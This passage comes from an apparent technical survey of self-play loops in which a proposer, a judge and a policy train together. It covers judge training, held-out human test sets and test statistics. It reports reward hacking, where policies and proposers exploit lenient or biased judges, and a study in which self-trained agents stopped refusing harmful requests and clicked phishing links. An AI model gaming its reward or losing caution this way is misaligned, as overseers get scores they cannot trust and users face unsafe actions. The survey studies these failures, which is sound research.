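Sun and colleagues then ran the loop without the second phase, judge training. At first, the reward dropped each time training switched between proposer and policy, because each faced a stronger counterpart, but it then recovered. By the third round, however, the proposer was writing questions that were far too hard or had no answer. The judge's marks on these questions were close to random, which gave the proposer a high reward, and the policy's test accuracy levelled off. When they restored judge training, accuracy rose for longer before levelling off, and a small amount of real verification data late in training raised it further. They present these results as curves and do not state the size of the differences.

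Random marks produce high rewards because they have high entropy, which averages 90% of the maximum if the judge in effect tosses a coin for each of eight attempts. The filter on reference answers offers limited protection because it relies on the same judge. If the judge tosses a coin there too, and the filter requires more than four acceptances out of eight, 36% of unanswerable questions will pass.

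The experiment is weaker evidence against fixed judges than it may appear. The judge received no training of its own, but it shared weights with the proposer and the policy, so it changed whenever either of them trained, unlike the separate, frozen judges in PAE and SEAgent. Those changes may have caused some of its errors.

### Preference labels that do not come from the judge

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) is designed to keep the judge's opinions out of its own training labels. The proposer writes mainly requests with no single correct answer, such as for a resignation email or a travel plan, and the judge scores each response. The proposer gets a higher reward for requests on which the policy scores badly, while the policy learns to score well.

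The judge trains on pairs of responses to the same request. Which response counts as better depends on how the system produced the two, and there are two kinds of pair:

- In a role pair, the policy and the proposer both answer the request. The policy's answer counts as better because only the policy has practised answering.
- In an amplification pair, the proposer divides the request into three to five simpler parts, the policy answers each part, and the proposer combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than one the policy wrote in a single attempt.

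Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, a standard way to learn from comparisons:

L = −log σ(J(better) − J(worse))

Here J is the judge's score, and σ converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the better response scores two points higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if the judge scores it two points lower.

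The labels can still be wrong, so Chu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the two responses in each pair. Its choices matched 87.9% of the labels on role pairs in the first round, but only about 66% later. They attribute the fall to harder requests, on which the policy and the proposer both struggle. On amplification pairs, the match rate started at 21.1%, when the policy often couldn't handle the separate parts, then passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70–80%. Training used equal numbers of both kinds, so judged by Opus's choices, only about 55% of the first-round labels were right, little better than chance.

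The ablations, with Qwen3-4B-Base as policy and proposer, show how much each kind of pair contributed after up to ten rounds:

| Version | Average on tasks with checkable answers | Average on open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Judge trained on role pairs only | 53.2 | 18.7 |
| Judge trained on amplification pairs only | 53.7 | 19.6 |
| Judge trained on both | 54.4 | 20.8 |

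With a fixed judge, the system achieved 82% of the full system's gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. This version kept pace for three rounds and then levelled off, while the version with a trained judge improved through the tenth. Judge training therefore mattered most in long runs and on tasks without definite answers. The gains were much smaller with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which improved by 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.4 on open-ended ones under the full system.

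The judge also improved on RM-Bench, an independent test of reward models. Its accuracy on the hardest pairs, in which the worse response has the more elaborate style, rose from 85.1% to 89.9%. But Chu and colleagues started with an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, whose developers had combined human and AI work to select the preference data used to train it.

### Training the judge on checked outcomes

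Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, adapt the tasks, policy and judge together and test the result on OSWorld. Evaluation scripts written by people provide much of the judge's supervision. The policy and the judge both start from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The judge looks at each step of an attempt and marks it three times, with +1 for progress and −1 for an error or no progress. The script gives the whole attempt an outcome O, which is +1 for success and −1 for failure. The value of a step is

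R = O + (S₁ + S₂ + S₃) / 3

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the judge's marks. The policy trains on R. Each mark S earns the judge a reward of R × S, which is positive if the mark has the same sign as R.

Suppose an attempt fails, and the judge gives one of its steps two approvals and one disapproval. Then R = −1 + 1/3 = −2/3, so each approval earns −2/3 and the disapproval earns +2/3. Since the average mark can't exceed 1, the judge can cancel the script's verdict but can't reverse it.

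Like GRPO, this method compares the three marks on a step with one another, so the judge learns nothing from a step when all three are the same. Errors that the judge makes every time are therefore the hardest to correct, although training on other steps might still correct some of them.

When the policy's success rate on a task goes above 80% or below 20%, a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, rewrites the task to be harder or easier, using a summary of the errors that the judge found. A harder version replaces the original only if it lowers the success rate but keeps it above 20%, and an easier version only if it raises the rate but keeps it below 80%. On OSWorld, the model can add or remove hints, but changing the goal requires a new evaluation script. Wang and colleagues prepared altered versions with new evaluation scripts for 47 of the 230 training tasks.

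The table shows the effect of each addition. The unfamiliar tasks use the Chrome browser or several applications at once, two categories that Wang and colleagues left out of training.

| What changes during training | Success on 230 familiar tasks | Success on 139 unfamiliar tasks | Judge's accuracy on steps | Judge's accuracy on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.4% | 16.1% | 86.0% | 55.2% |
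| Policy | 48.3% | 19.8% | 86.0% | 55.2% |
| Policy and judge | 49.6% | 20.0% | 88.7% | 57.6% |
| Policy, judge and tasks | 52.1% | 21.3% | 91.3% | 60.4% |

Most of the gain came from training the policy with a fixed judge. Training the judge as well added 1.3 points on familiar tasks (about three tasks) and 0.2 points on unfamiliar ones (less than one task). Adapting the tasks added 2.5 and 1.3 points, respectively. The unfamiliar tasks are the better test because the 230 familiar tasks appear to be the ones used in training.

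Judge training helped more in ALFWorld, where it added 4.5 points on familiar tasks and 2.5 on unfamiliar ones. The judge there started much weaker, at 47.0% accuracy on steps, so it may have had more room to improve.

In another OSWorld experiment, a policy that learned only from the trained judge's marks did better than one that learned only from the scripts' verdicts. A trained judge may therefore be able to replace scripts on new tasks, which would save a lot of human work, although this judge had learned from scripts first.

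### Repairing a reward system from diagnosed failures

The standard of judgement can also change while the scoring model stays fixed. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested one such method, *EvoRS*, on writing and role-play. The reward comes from a small program that combines graded scores, checklists and penalties, with Qwen3.5-27B doing the scoring. Every five training steps, a separate designer model, GPT-5.4, examines recent responses and how the program scored them.

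The designer looks for responses that earn high scores without doing what the task requires, new kinds of response that the criteria don't cover, and scores too similar to guide training. If it finds a clear fault, it proposes several repairs. Otherwise, it leaves the program unchanged.

A fix has to address the cause of the failure. Suppose the policy starts inventing statistics, and the designer adds accuracy as a fifth criterion. A response that scores 0.9 on the first four criteria and 0.1 on accuracy still averages 0.74. A separate penalty for invented facts could lower its reward much further.

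Each proposed repair must pass a test that Li and colleagues call matched replay, in which the current program and all the candidates score the same recent responses. A successful candidate corrects the scores of the faulty responses, preserves the rewards of sound ones, and keeps enough difference between the scores of responses to the same prompt for GRPO to learn from. If no candidate improves on the current program, it stays in use.

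With these repairs, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 54.9 to 57.0 on WritingBench and from 60.9 to 65.7 on CoSER, a role-play benchmark. A blind audit of the writing found known signs of reward hacking in 6.5% of responses, compared with 7.7% before training and 13.8% after training with a fixed set of criteria.

Li and colleagues also trained a policy from the start with the final reward program, leaving it unchanged throughout. The scores were only 56.3 and 60.6, so the benefit did not come simply from having a better program. A reward that suits a policy late in training may suit it less well at the beginning. Removing the full method's option to reject all proposed repairs lowered its scores to 56.8 and 63.9.

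Matched replay can test a repair only on responses the policy has already produced. Once the policy trains on the new program, it may learn to exploit a different fault, and it will keep earning reward that way until a later diagnosis identifies the fault.

### Learning the loop's own errors

A judge that keeps learning may also learn the loop's mistakes. How likely this is depends on where its new labels come from.

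| System | Source of the new labels | How errors can enter |
|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, Huang and colleagues | The current policy's most common answer | The majority is wrong, or the question has no answer |
| ECHO, Li and colleagues | Change in a fixed evaluator's score after advice | The evaluator is wrong |
| Agentic Self-Learning, Sun and colleagues | Apparently the judge's own earlier marks | Training reinforces the judge's most frequent verdict |
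| J-Zero, Chu and colleagues | The way the system produced each response | The supposedly better response is worse |
| RLAnything, Wang and colleagues | Evaluation scripts combined with the judge's own marks | The script is wrong, or the judge makes the same error every time |
| EvoRS, Li and colleagues | GPT-5.4's diagnoses of recent responses | GPT-5.4 misses or misreads a fault |

J-Zero's labels don't come directly from the judge, but the judge still influences them. The policy is trained to write answers that the judge scores highly. If the judge favours padded answers, the policy's answers may become more padded than the proposer's. Role pairs would then label the padded answers as better, which would strengthen the judge's bias. The falling reliability of role pairs is consistent with this, although harder requests could also explain it. The judge's improvement on RM-Bench is evidence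 against a general drift toward elaborate style, but other biases could still grow.

*Tempo-Zero* (2026) measures how often agreement within a loop would give the wrong label. It trains models on questions about simulated videos and obtains the correct answers by running the simulation. A majority vote would have chosen the wrong answer in 52.5% of 7,420 groups of eight attempts. In half of those cases, or 26.3% of all groups, at least one attempt was correct. In 14.8% of all groups, all eight attempts gave the same wrong answer. A filter that keeps only questions with high agreement would retain those errors, and a judge trained on the results would learn to treat them as correct.

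Li and colleagues developed R-Quest to make R-Zero more stable. First, a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, identifies invalid questions in a starting set and answers the valid ones. The policy learns from these examples to reject faulty questions. In each later round, the policy checks every new question nine times. If most checks reject a question, the proposer loses reward and the question stays out of training. A second check, by a frozen copy of the original model, discourages repetition.

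After ten rounds of training with R-Quest, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 5.75 points higher on maths than before training, whereas with R-Zero it scored 11.57 points lower. Both systems used majority answers as training labels. R-Quest also mixed some of the original GPT-5.6-Sol examples into every round so that the policy could still recognise invalid questions.

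## The view that outside evidence is indispensable: human tasks for training and for testing

Several of the judges that kept learning had help from outside the loop. People wrote the evaluation scripts in RLAnything, and stronger models supplied the diagnoses in EvoRS and the starting examples in R-Quest. Some researchers conclude that any system of proposer, judge and policy needs such help. If the three parts are checked only against one another, they can converge on a wrong standard that none of their own measurements will reveal.

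### Why a closed loop cannot check itself

The loop can measure the judged pass rate q, but not the true pass rate p or the judge's error rates, so it can't distinguish a task of ideal difficulty from an impossible one that the judge marks leniently.

A small amount of outside evidence can expose a large error. In the earlier example of a lenient judge, 270 of the 365 accepted runs were failures. Someone who checked five accepted runs at random would find at least one failure 99.9% of the time. Measuring the size of an error or finding out whether it is growing takes much more checking.

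In their August 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy, from a person marking every attempt to a loop in which the policy, rewards, tasks and environments all change together. They argue that claims about the most autonomous loops need the most evidence: scores on external tests throughout training, a record of any gap between the loop's reward and an independent evaluation, measures of whether the tasks remain varied, and comparison runs with one component frozen. They also warn that a test is circular if the same family of judges supplies both the training reward and the final score. People therefore still have to audit the results even if they no longer mark every attempt.

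A separate argument concerns what a closed loop can learn. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, consider a single model that plays all three roles. Its questions, answers and marks all come from one source, the model's own weights, and transforming a fixed source adds no information in the standard sense of information theory. They therefore ask how much of the generated data a limited learner can use. Such a learner looks for the model P that minimises

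|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

where X is the data. The first term is the length of the description of the patterns found, and the second measures what remains unpredictable. The learnable information is the first term at the minimum. A thousand copies of one sum contain almost none, because the pattern is trivial. Random digits also contain almost none, because they have no pattern. Varied problems with a common method of solution contain more.

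By this measure a closed loop can still improve for a while, because some problems are easier to set than to solve. For example, a proposer can multiply two large primes and ask for the factors, and the policy may learn something by searching for them. But Liu and colleagues argue that without new material the loop eventually reuses what it has. They recommend that the proposer look for outside information that matches the policy's current failures. They think a fixed collection of documents is not enough, because the loop eventually keeps training on the same material.

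Their experiments support only part of this argument. In a self-play coding task, the estimated learnable information fluctuated sharply from round to round instead of growing steadily. But they didn't test whether outside information would have prevented this. They also acknowledge that the measure is new and that learnable patterns may not be useful.

That last concession matters for co-adaptation because if a judge always accepts failures that end with a confident claim, a policy can easily learn that regular pattern. The information argument can explain why a loop runs out of things to learn, but a loop with plenty of learnable information may still train the policy to do the wrong things.

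### Real answers for the judge

Outside evidence can enter training through the judge. In Agentic Self-Learning, Sun and colleagues gave the judge real verification data in the third round, which raised accuracy late in training. The amount equaled 1% of the training data for Search-R1, an earlier search agent that learned from existing questions with known answers. Like the judge's test, the data paired questions with correct and wrong answers.

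Sun and colleagues recommend using self-generated data for most of training and adding a small set of real examples near the end, when progress slows. They do not report the effect of adding the same examples earlier.

They attribute the gain to a better judge, but the judge and the policy share weights, so training the judge on real questions and correct answers may also have taught the policy directly. Training a judge with separate weights on the same examples would help distinguish the two effects.

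### How much outside material training needs

In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) added human examples to R-Zero's loop and called the result R-Few. The examples came from WebInstruct, a collection of about 232,000 questions and answers from the web. One version of R-Few used a random 1% of the collection (about 2,300 examples), and another used 5% (about 11,600).

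The human examples enter the loop in two places. The proposer sees zero to five of them before writing each question, as examples to follow. The policy then trains on a mixture of human and generated questions of medium difficulty, with extra weight on the human ones. The labels for generated questions still come from the policy's majority answer, so the human examples can't directly correct a wrong label.

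The human examples seem to have kept the proposer's questions from degenerating. In R-Zero, a score for the variety of word pairs in the questions fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 training steps. It later recovered, but only as the questions became much longer, which adds new word pairs without adding new ideas. In R-Few, both variety and length stayed stable.

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses documents instead of human questions. The proposer reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents, writes a question about it and takes the answer from the text. The policy must answer without seeing the passage, and a program compares its answer with the proposer's. The proposer's reward is highest when the policy answers correctly half the time. One model plays both roles, but the document gives the proposer information that the policy lacks.

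The table shows average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. Yu and colleagues compiled the figures, taking SPICE's results from the SPICE paper. General-Reasoner is a model trained on all of WebInstruct.

| System | Outside material | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
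| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 20,000 documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | About 232,000 human examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

For the smaller model, the first 2,300 examples added 1.7 points to R-Zero's score and the next 9,300 added 0.8. The full collection was still clearly better. For the larger model, R-Few with 5% of the data scored 0.7 points higher than General-Reasoner, but only because of AMC, a set of competition problems. Without AMC, General-Reasoner is ahead by 0.1 points, so it is safer to conclude that the two were about equal.

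R-Few's results show that a few thousand examples can help, but not how. Yu and colleagues do not report runs in which only the proposer or only the policy received the examples, or runs that trained on the 2,300 or 11,600 examples without self-play. Some of the gain may therefore come from ordinary learning from good questions rather than from a more stable loop.

SPICE tested the effect of its documents separately. On a wider set of tests, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 35.8%. Training raised the score to 43.9% with the documents and 40.7% without them. The version without documents therefore achieved about 60% of the gain. SPICE used a single corpus of 20,000 documents, so the experiment doesn't show how many are necessary, but it is some evidence against the claim that a fixed corpus cannot help.

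The content of the outside material also affected which skills improved. SPICE averaged 53.4% on maths and 29.8% on general reasoning when it used only mathematical documents, and 44.4% and 37.0% when it used only general ones. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they drew R-Few's examples from one subject at a time. Each subject usually helped most with its own category of test questions, although mathematics helped across many categories. A few thousand examples can therefore influence what a loop learns as well as stabilise it, and a poor selection could misdirect training.

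Documents supply facts but do not guarantee correct grading. SPICE accepts any question in the right format, so the proposer can still misread a passage and supply a wrong answer. For a computer-use agent, a software manual might help the proposer find features it would otherwise overlook, but it would not show whether the agent had saved the right file.

### Building a test the loop never sees

Outside evidence can also be used for testing. This requires human tasks that are new to the proposer, the judge and the policy, and a scoring method that does not rely on the training judge.

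People who use the software should write the test tasks, because a test that researchers choose from the proposer's output will share the proposer's omissions. The next step is to separate these tasks from anything the loop may use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping related tasks and their variants on the same side of the split. If a training task asks for a report in the Invoices folder, a test task that asks for the same report in the Archive folder measures little that is new. Testing whether skills transfer to unfamiliar software requires holding out whole applications.

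The test tasks must also stay out of the proposer's examples, the data used to tune the judge's instructions, and any guidebook or memory that persists between rounds. Published tasks may already be in a model's original training data, so at least some of the test tasks should be new.

Where possible, a program should inspect the final state of the machine, using checks that people have written and tested. Otherwise, people have to mark the attempts without seeing the judge's verdict or one another's marks. *SoK* (2026), a review of automated grading for legal exams, reports that the second person to grade an exam agrees more with the first grade when they can see it, so the agreement overstates how reliable the marks are. Some tasks also have several defensible outcomes. When markers were forced to choose one, judges selected for agreeing with their labels performed up to 31% worse.

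Checking the judge requires a separate set of human marks. Researchers can use these marks to estimate s and f or to improve the judge's instructions, but the final test must use other tasks. *SoK* advises repeating the calibration whenever the judge's model changes, because updates have shifted graders' severity by as much as 133 points out of 1,000.

State checks take much less human time than human marking over a long training run. Marking took 47 minutes per attempt in OSReward. At that rate, 500 attempts would take about 390 hours, and every new checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) would take another 390. A program that checks the state takes time to write, but it can then score every checkpoint.

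### Progress on proposed tasks

Zhou and colleagues hid both the human tasks and the true success checks from PAE during training, which let them detect a weakness that the loop's own results would not have shown. They trained a version of the policy that chose actions directly, without first writing any reasoning. It improved on the proposed tasks but did much worse than the full system on the human-written tasks in WebArena Easy.

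They suggest that written reasoning helps the policy apply a skill it learned on one task to a different request. Without it, the policy may learn sequences of actions that suit the proposer's typical tasks. Someone who looked only at results on proposed tasks would have seen both versions improve and might have chosen the cheaper one, without written reasoning.

However, this comparison can't separate two possible causes, because an automatic judge scored the proposed tasks while programs checked the human ones. The version without reasoning may have transferred poorly, or the judge may have overstated its progress on the proposed tasks. Scoring both sets of tasks by both methods would separate these effects. If true success rose on the proposed tasks but not on the human ones, the proposed tasks would be too narrow, whereas a rise in judged success alone would mean the judge had overstated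 progress.

Zhou and colleagues also compared their judge with human markers on 200 attempts per method. Averaged over each method, the judge's and the markers' success rates differed by only 1.7 percentage points. They disagreed much more on individual attempts, but false acceptances and false rejections partly cancelled out in the averages. A judge can therefore be accurate enough to rank finished agents and still make errors that a policy could learn to exploit.

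### How many tasks a test needs

If a policy succeeds on a share p of possible tasks, its score on n independently chosen tasks has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At p = 0.30, the standard error is √(0.21/100) ≈ 4.6 percentage points for 100 tasks and √(0.21/500) ≈ 2.0 percentage points for 500. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so a policy with a true rate of 30% could easily score from 21% to 39% on the smaller test, or from 26% to 34% on the larger one.

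Detecting a decline between two checkpoints is harder than measuring one score, because both scores have sampling error. With a separate set of 500 tasks for each checkpoint, the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 points, so a fall from 30% to 25% is less than two standard errors. An 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% significance level would require about 1,250 tasks per checkpoint.

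Giving both checkpoints the same tasks makes the test more sensitive. Let b be the share of tasks that only the earlier checkpoint solves, and c the share that only the later one solves. The decline is b − c, with a standard error of

√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

Suppose the later checkpoint newly fails 10% of the tasks and newly solves 5%. With 500 tasks, the standard error is 1.7 points, so the five-point decline is now almost three standard errors. About 460 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting it. The table shows the smallest fall from 30% that each test would detect with that probability. The last row assumes that the later checkpoint newly solves 5% of the tasks.

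| | 100 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of one score | 4.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Detectable fall, different tasks for each checkpoint | About 16 points | About 8 points |
| Detectable fall, same tasks for both checkpoints | About 13 points | About 5 points |

A test with 100 tasks can therefore catch a collapse but will usually miss a moderate decline. Rewording each task five times does not make the test as informative as one with 500 separate tasks. If the policy always passes or fails all five versions together, the extra versions add no information about how it handles other tasks.

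PAE's main result is a 6.6-point rise in the policy's success rate on the 208 tasks of WebArena Easy. If the two success rates were single scores on separate sets of tasks, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 4 points. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because Zhou and colleagues used the same tasks for both and averaged the scores over several training rounds, but estimating it would require the results for each task.

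Detecting a slow decline requires comparing each later checkpoint with the same early one. If the policy loses two points per round, even a test with 500 tasks will usually show no clear change from one round to the next, but the total loss since the early checkpoint will eventually be large enough to see.

An overall score can also hide a decline in one area, as the mixed average did in *Survive or Collapse*. But reporting a separate score for each area doesn't help much when the test is small. If 100 tasks are split equally among ten applications, each application has only ten tasks, and a score of 30% on one of them has a standard error of 14.5 percentage points. Detecting whether the policy is getting worse at spreadsheets requires a test with many spreadsheet tasks.

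### How repeated use wears out a test

Researchers often test many checkpoints and keep the best. The winning score is then too high because it partly reflects good luck. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 30% and their sampling errors are independent. The highest score will average about 37% on a test with 100 tasks and 33% on one with 500. The bias is smaller, but still present, when all the checkpoints attempt the same tasks, because their errors are correlated.

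The inflated score can also make later checkpoints seem worse when they are just as good as the winner but had only ordinary luck. A researcher who compares them with the best earlier score could stop a healthy training run.

Repeated selection also passes information from the test to the system, even if the policy never sees a test task. Each time researchers use the test score to choose a checkpoint, a proposer prompt or a version of the judge, they favour whatever suits those particular tasks. After enough choices, the score no longer shows how the system would perform on new tasks.

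The usual remedy is to divide the human tasks into two sets, one for making choices during training and one for the final measurement. If scores keep rising on the first set but not on the second, those choices have probably overfit to the first set. Researchers can overfit to the second set too if they return to it after every disappointing result, so a long project needs a supply of new tasks.

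### When the measure itself learns

The same separation is necessary when an evaluation method learns from human marks. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a metric for agents that create and revise their own skills. The metric combines small detectors, each for one kind of fault. An evolutionary search tries different combinations and favours those that agree with a reference set of just ten items, while also taking account of consensus on unlabelled outputs. Zhang and colleagues then audit the result against a second reference set that the metric never has access to.

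Ten items can guide such a search but are too few to validate its result. If each item has a yes-or-no label, a random metric has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten, so a search through several thousand such metrics would probably find one that does. Even a metric chosen in advance could match all ten and still be wrong on as many as a quarter of new cases. Consensus methods such as voting among judges cannot reveal shared mistakes.

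The second set can reveal these problems because the search did not adapt to it. Zhou's hidden answers served the same purpose in the maths experiments on lenient judges. This works only while the set stays separate. If researchers revise the metric each time it fails the audit, they are indirectly training on the audit.

*SkillCoach* (2026) applies a similar test to self-revising rubrics. It compares the first and final rubrics on 50 cases from ten task families not used in the revisions. For each case, people prepared a reference listing the skills and steps that a good attempt should include. The rubrics' coverage of the important points rose from 71.6 to 83.7. A separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the rubrics with the references, so people did not score the rubrics directly.

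### Why success rates are not enough

A policy can complete more tasks and still become less safe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested SEAgent before and after self-training on 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for computer-use agents. Some cases contained harmful user instructions, while others contained dangers in the environment, such as phishing websites. Programs checked whether the agent had completed an unsafe action.

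The overall rate of unsafe completions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. It rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites and from 40.0% to 70.0% on operating system tasks. The rate fell in one category, from 44.4% to 12.5% on reCAPTCHA tests, which are meant to keep out automated users.

If all 140 cases were scored in both tests, the overall increase would be about 2.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. The category figures are much less certain because each category has few cases. Some percentages also imply that the number of scored cases changed between the tests, so the before-and-after comparison is not exact.

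Part of the increase may reflect greater skill, since an agent that can finish more tasks can also finish more harmful ones. But its choices also changed. Shao and colleagues report that the agent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before training, but followed the instructions and clicked on the sites afterward. For example, the trained agent started work on a request to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers.

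The training loop did little to preserve this caution. A judge that checks only whether a task was completed gives no credit for refusing a harmful one, and a curriculum of ordinary software tasks offers little practice in recognising danger. The agent's measured performance could therefore improve steadily while it became less cautious.

A more reliable checker would not solve this problem. Shao and colleagues also tested Absolute Zero models, which train on code that an interpreter can run. The 7-billion-parameter coding model refused 31.3% of requests for malicious code before self-training and 0.6% afterwards. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the refusal rate fell from 32.5% to 5.0%.

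The experiments had no matching run with human-written tasks, so they do not establish that self-written tasks were the cause. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals. The results still show why the held-out test needs its own safety cases, including requests the agent should refuse and dangers it should notice while doing legitimate work. Repeating these cases during training could reveal a decline in safety early. When Shao and colleagues tested Absolute Zero models every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

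### The case for training without human data

Researchers who train without human data make three points in reply. The first is that writing tasks by hand takes a lot of work. In Agentic Self-Learning, Sun and colleagues trained on about 1,000, 10,000 and 46,000 generated search questions, and accuracy improved with each increase. A proposer can produce that many questions without human writers.

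Second, Zhou and colleagues argue that a small set of human task templates fails to cover much of what users will ask, so an agent trained on them will be unprepared for real use. They tested PAE on 500 tasks from 85 websites that the agent had never visited in training. Success rates rose from 9.1% to 16.3% for the 7-billion-parameter policy and from 16.1% to 21.4% for a 34-billion-parameter policy. This is good evidence that the skills transferred to new sites, but weaker evidence of coverage, because Claude 3 Sonnet wrote the 500 tasks and may have left out the same unusual requests that a model-based proposer would.

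Third, closed loops have produced real gains. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, R-Zero improved the 4-billion-parameter model by 6.3 points, half the gain from 232,000 human examples. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, Search-R1 learned quickly from its real questions but soon levelled off and then got worse, while Agentic Self-Learning kept improving and eventually overtook it without any labelled data. Human training data is therefore neither necessary for progress nor enough to prevent a decline.

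This is a strong argument against requiring people to supply the training tasks, but a much weaker one against using human tasks for testing, because the tests that established R-Zero's gain and Search-R1's decline used questions from outside the loop. Testing also needs fewer human tasks than training. A set of 500 well-made tasks can detect a five-point fall, while even R-Few's smaller version used more than 2,000 human examples for training.

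## Does updating the judge stop co-adaptation or hide it?

J-Zero kept improving for ten rounds when its judge trained alongside the policy, but levelled off after about three when the judge stayed fixed. That favours updating the judge, but an updated judge is harder to trust. A frozen judge's blind spots and scoring standard stay the same across rounds, whereas an update can remove a blind spot or create a new one, and makes scores from different rounds hard to compare.

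Suppose the true pass rate stays at 20% and the judge accepts 95% of successes. If an update to the judge raises the share of failures it accepts from 30% to 60%, the judged pass rate rises from 43% to 67% although the policy hasn't changed.

Researchers can measure an update's effect by having the old and new judges mark the same attempts and comparing both sets of marks with the true outcomes. Suppose the old judge accepted 30% of the policy's failures before a round of training and accepts 50% of its failures afterwards. If the new judge accepts 35% of those later failures, the update helped even though f rose overall, because the policy's change added 20 points and the judge's change removed 15. If the new judge accepts 65%, the update made the problem worse.

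### A frozen judge with new information

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting model as judge. The proposer reads a Wikipedia article and writes an open-ended task about it. The policy answers the task by searching, without access to the article. The judge reads the article, writes a list of criteria for that task, and marks each criterion as met or unmet.

They chose this design mainly to avoid depending on curated prompts and stronger models. The judge doesn't need to be more capable than the policy, because it has a document that the policy lacks.

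Qwen3-8B's average on eight open-ended benchmarks rose from 37.7 to 43.1 over three rounds, compared with 41.5 after training on about 9,000 curated prompts with the same judge. It reached 44.8 after six rounds, but the gain per round shrank from about two points to 0.4. A different model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored the benchmarks, so the policy could not have raised its results just by exploiting its own judge.

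The frozen judge tended to give longer answers higher marks, so Kwan and colleagues added a length penalty. Without it, the policy shortened its reasoning to make room for longer answers, and its average fell to 32.8 by the third round, well below where it started. They also had the judge reject tasks that were unrelated to the article or named things too vaguely to look up. Without those checks, the proposer drifted to generic tasks that still earned moderate marks, and the average fell to 37.4. Both versions looked normal through the second round.

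This is a good practical argument for freezing the judge. Its blind spots stayed the same long enough for people to find them and add safeguards, though such safeguards cover only the faults that somebody has noticed.

SCOPE's ablations do not include an updated judge, so they can't show that freezing the judge is better. They suggest that the judge's ability was not yet the main limit. In a one-round test, having a 32-billion-parameter model write the criteria instead of the 8-billion-parameter one raised the score by only 0.5 points, while using a 4-billion-parameter model lowered it by 2.8. The size of the model that applied the criteria made little difference.

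The reason SCOPE's frozen judge lasted longer than J-Zero's is less clear. J-Zero trained its policy for 15 steps per round, so the version with a frozen judge levelled off after about 45 steps, whereas SCOPE's policy was still improving after 120. The models and batch sizes differ, so the step counts are only roughly comparable. One likely reason is that J-Zero's frozen judge applied the same learned scale to every response, while SCOPE's wrote new criteria from a new document each time, which brought new information into its standard even though its weights were fixed.

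### Slowing the judge down

*A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) uses a system small enough to measure without sampling error. Each output is a sequence of four tokens from a vocabulary of eight, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 possible outputs. Every output has a fixed true quality that is hidden from the judge. The system has a policy and a judge, each a small neural network, but no proposer. The judge starts with a partly accurate ranking of the outputs.

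In the basic version, the judge retrains on the policy's outputs after every policy update. Across five runs, true quality rose sharply in the first iteration and then almost stopped rising. By the third iteration, the policy was producing nearly the same output every time. The judge then had little variety to learn from, and its ranking of the 4,096 outputs grew less accurate, but the score it gave the policy rose until the end of training.

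Sarr then tried several remedies. The table gives the final averages for each remedy's best setting. Judge accuracy is measured by the rank correlation between the judge's scores and true quality.

| Judge | True quality of the policy's output | Judge's correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Updated after every policy update | 1.594 | 0.449 |
| Frozen | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| Average of several judges | 1.747 | 0.480 |
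| Reset periodically to its starting state | 1.770 | 0.718 |
| Updated after every tenth policy update | 1.912 | 0.674 |
| The same, with corrections from a small set of true labels | 1.977 | 0.715 |
| Continually corrected with true quality | 2.214 | 0.993 |

A frozen judge keeps its starting accuracy, so the accuracy of the basic version's judge must have fallen from about 0.72 to 0.45. Updating the judge a tenth as often closed about half the gap between the basic version and the version with continual correction. The small labelled set raised that share to 62%.

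Freezing the judge barely helped, so slower updates are not always better. The slowly updated judge trained a much better policy than the frozen one did, even though it was slightly less accurate across all possible outputs. Accuracy on the outputs the policy is currently producing may matter more than overall accuracy, and occasional changes in the judge may also keep the policy exploring.

Chance could explain part of the pattern. One of the five basic runs got stuck at much lower quality and pulled the average down. Averaging several judges seems to have helped mainly by preventing this. Sarr also reports the best of several settings for each remedy. The experiment supports the claim that a judge's score can keep rising after progress stops more strongly than it supports any particular update schedule.

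### Changing the judge only at set boundaries

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) proposes a compromise between frozen and constantly updated judges. The system searches for better prompts and code around a language model whose weights stay fixed, and keeps an archive of the versions it has tried. Each version can contain both an agent, such as a writer of scientific papers, and a judge, such as a paper reviewer.

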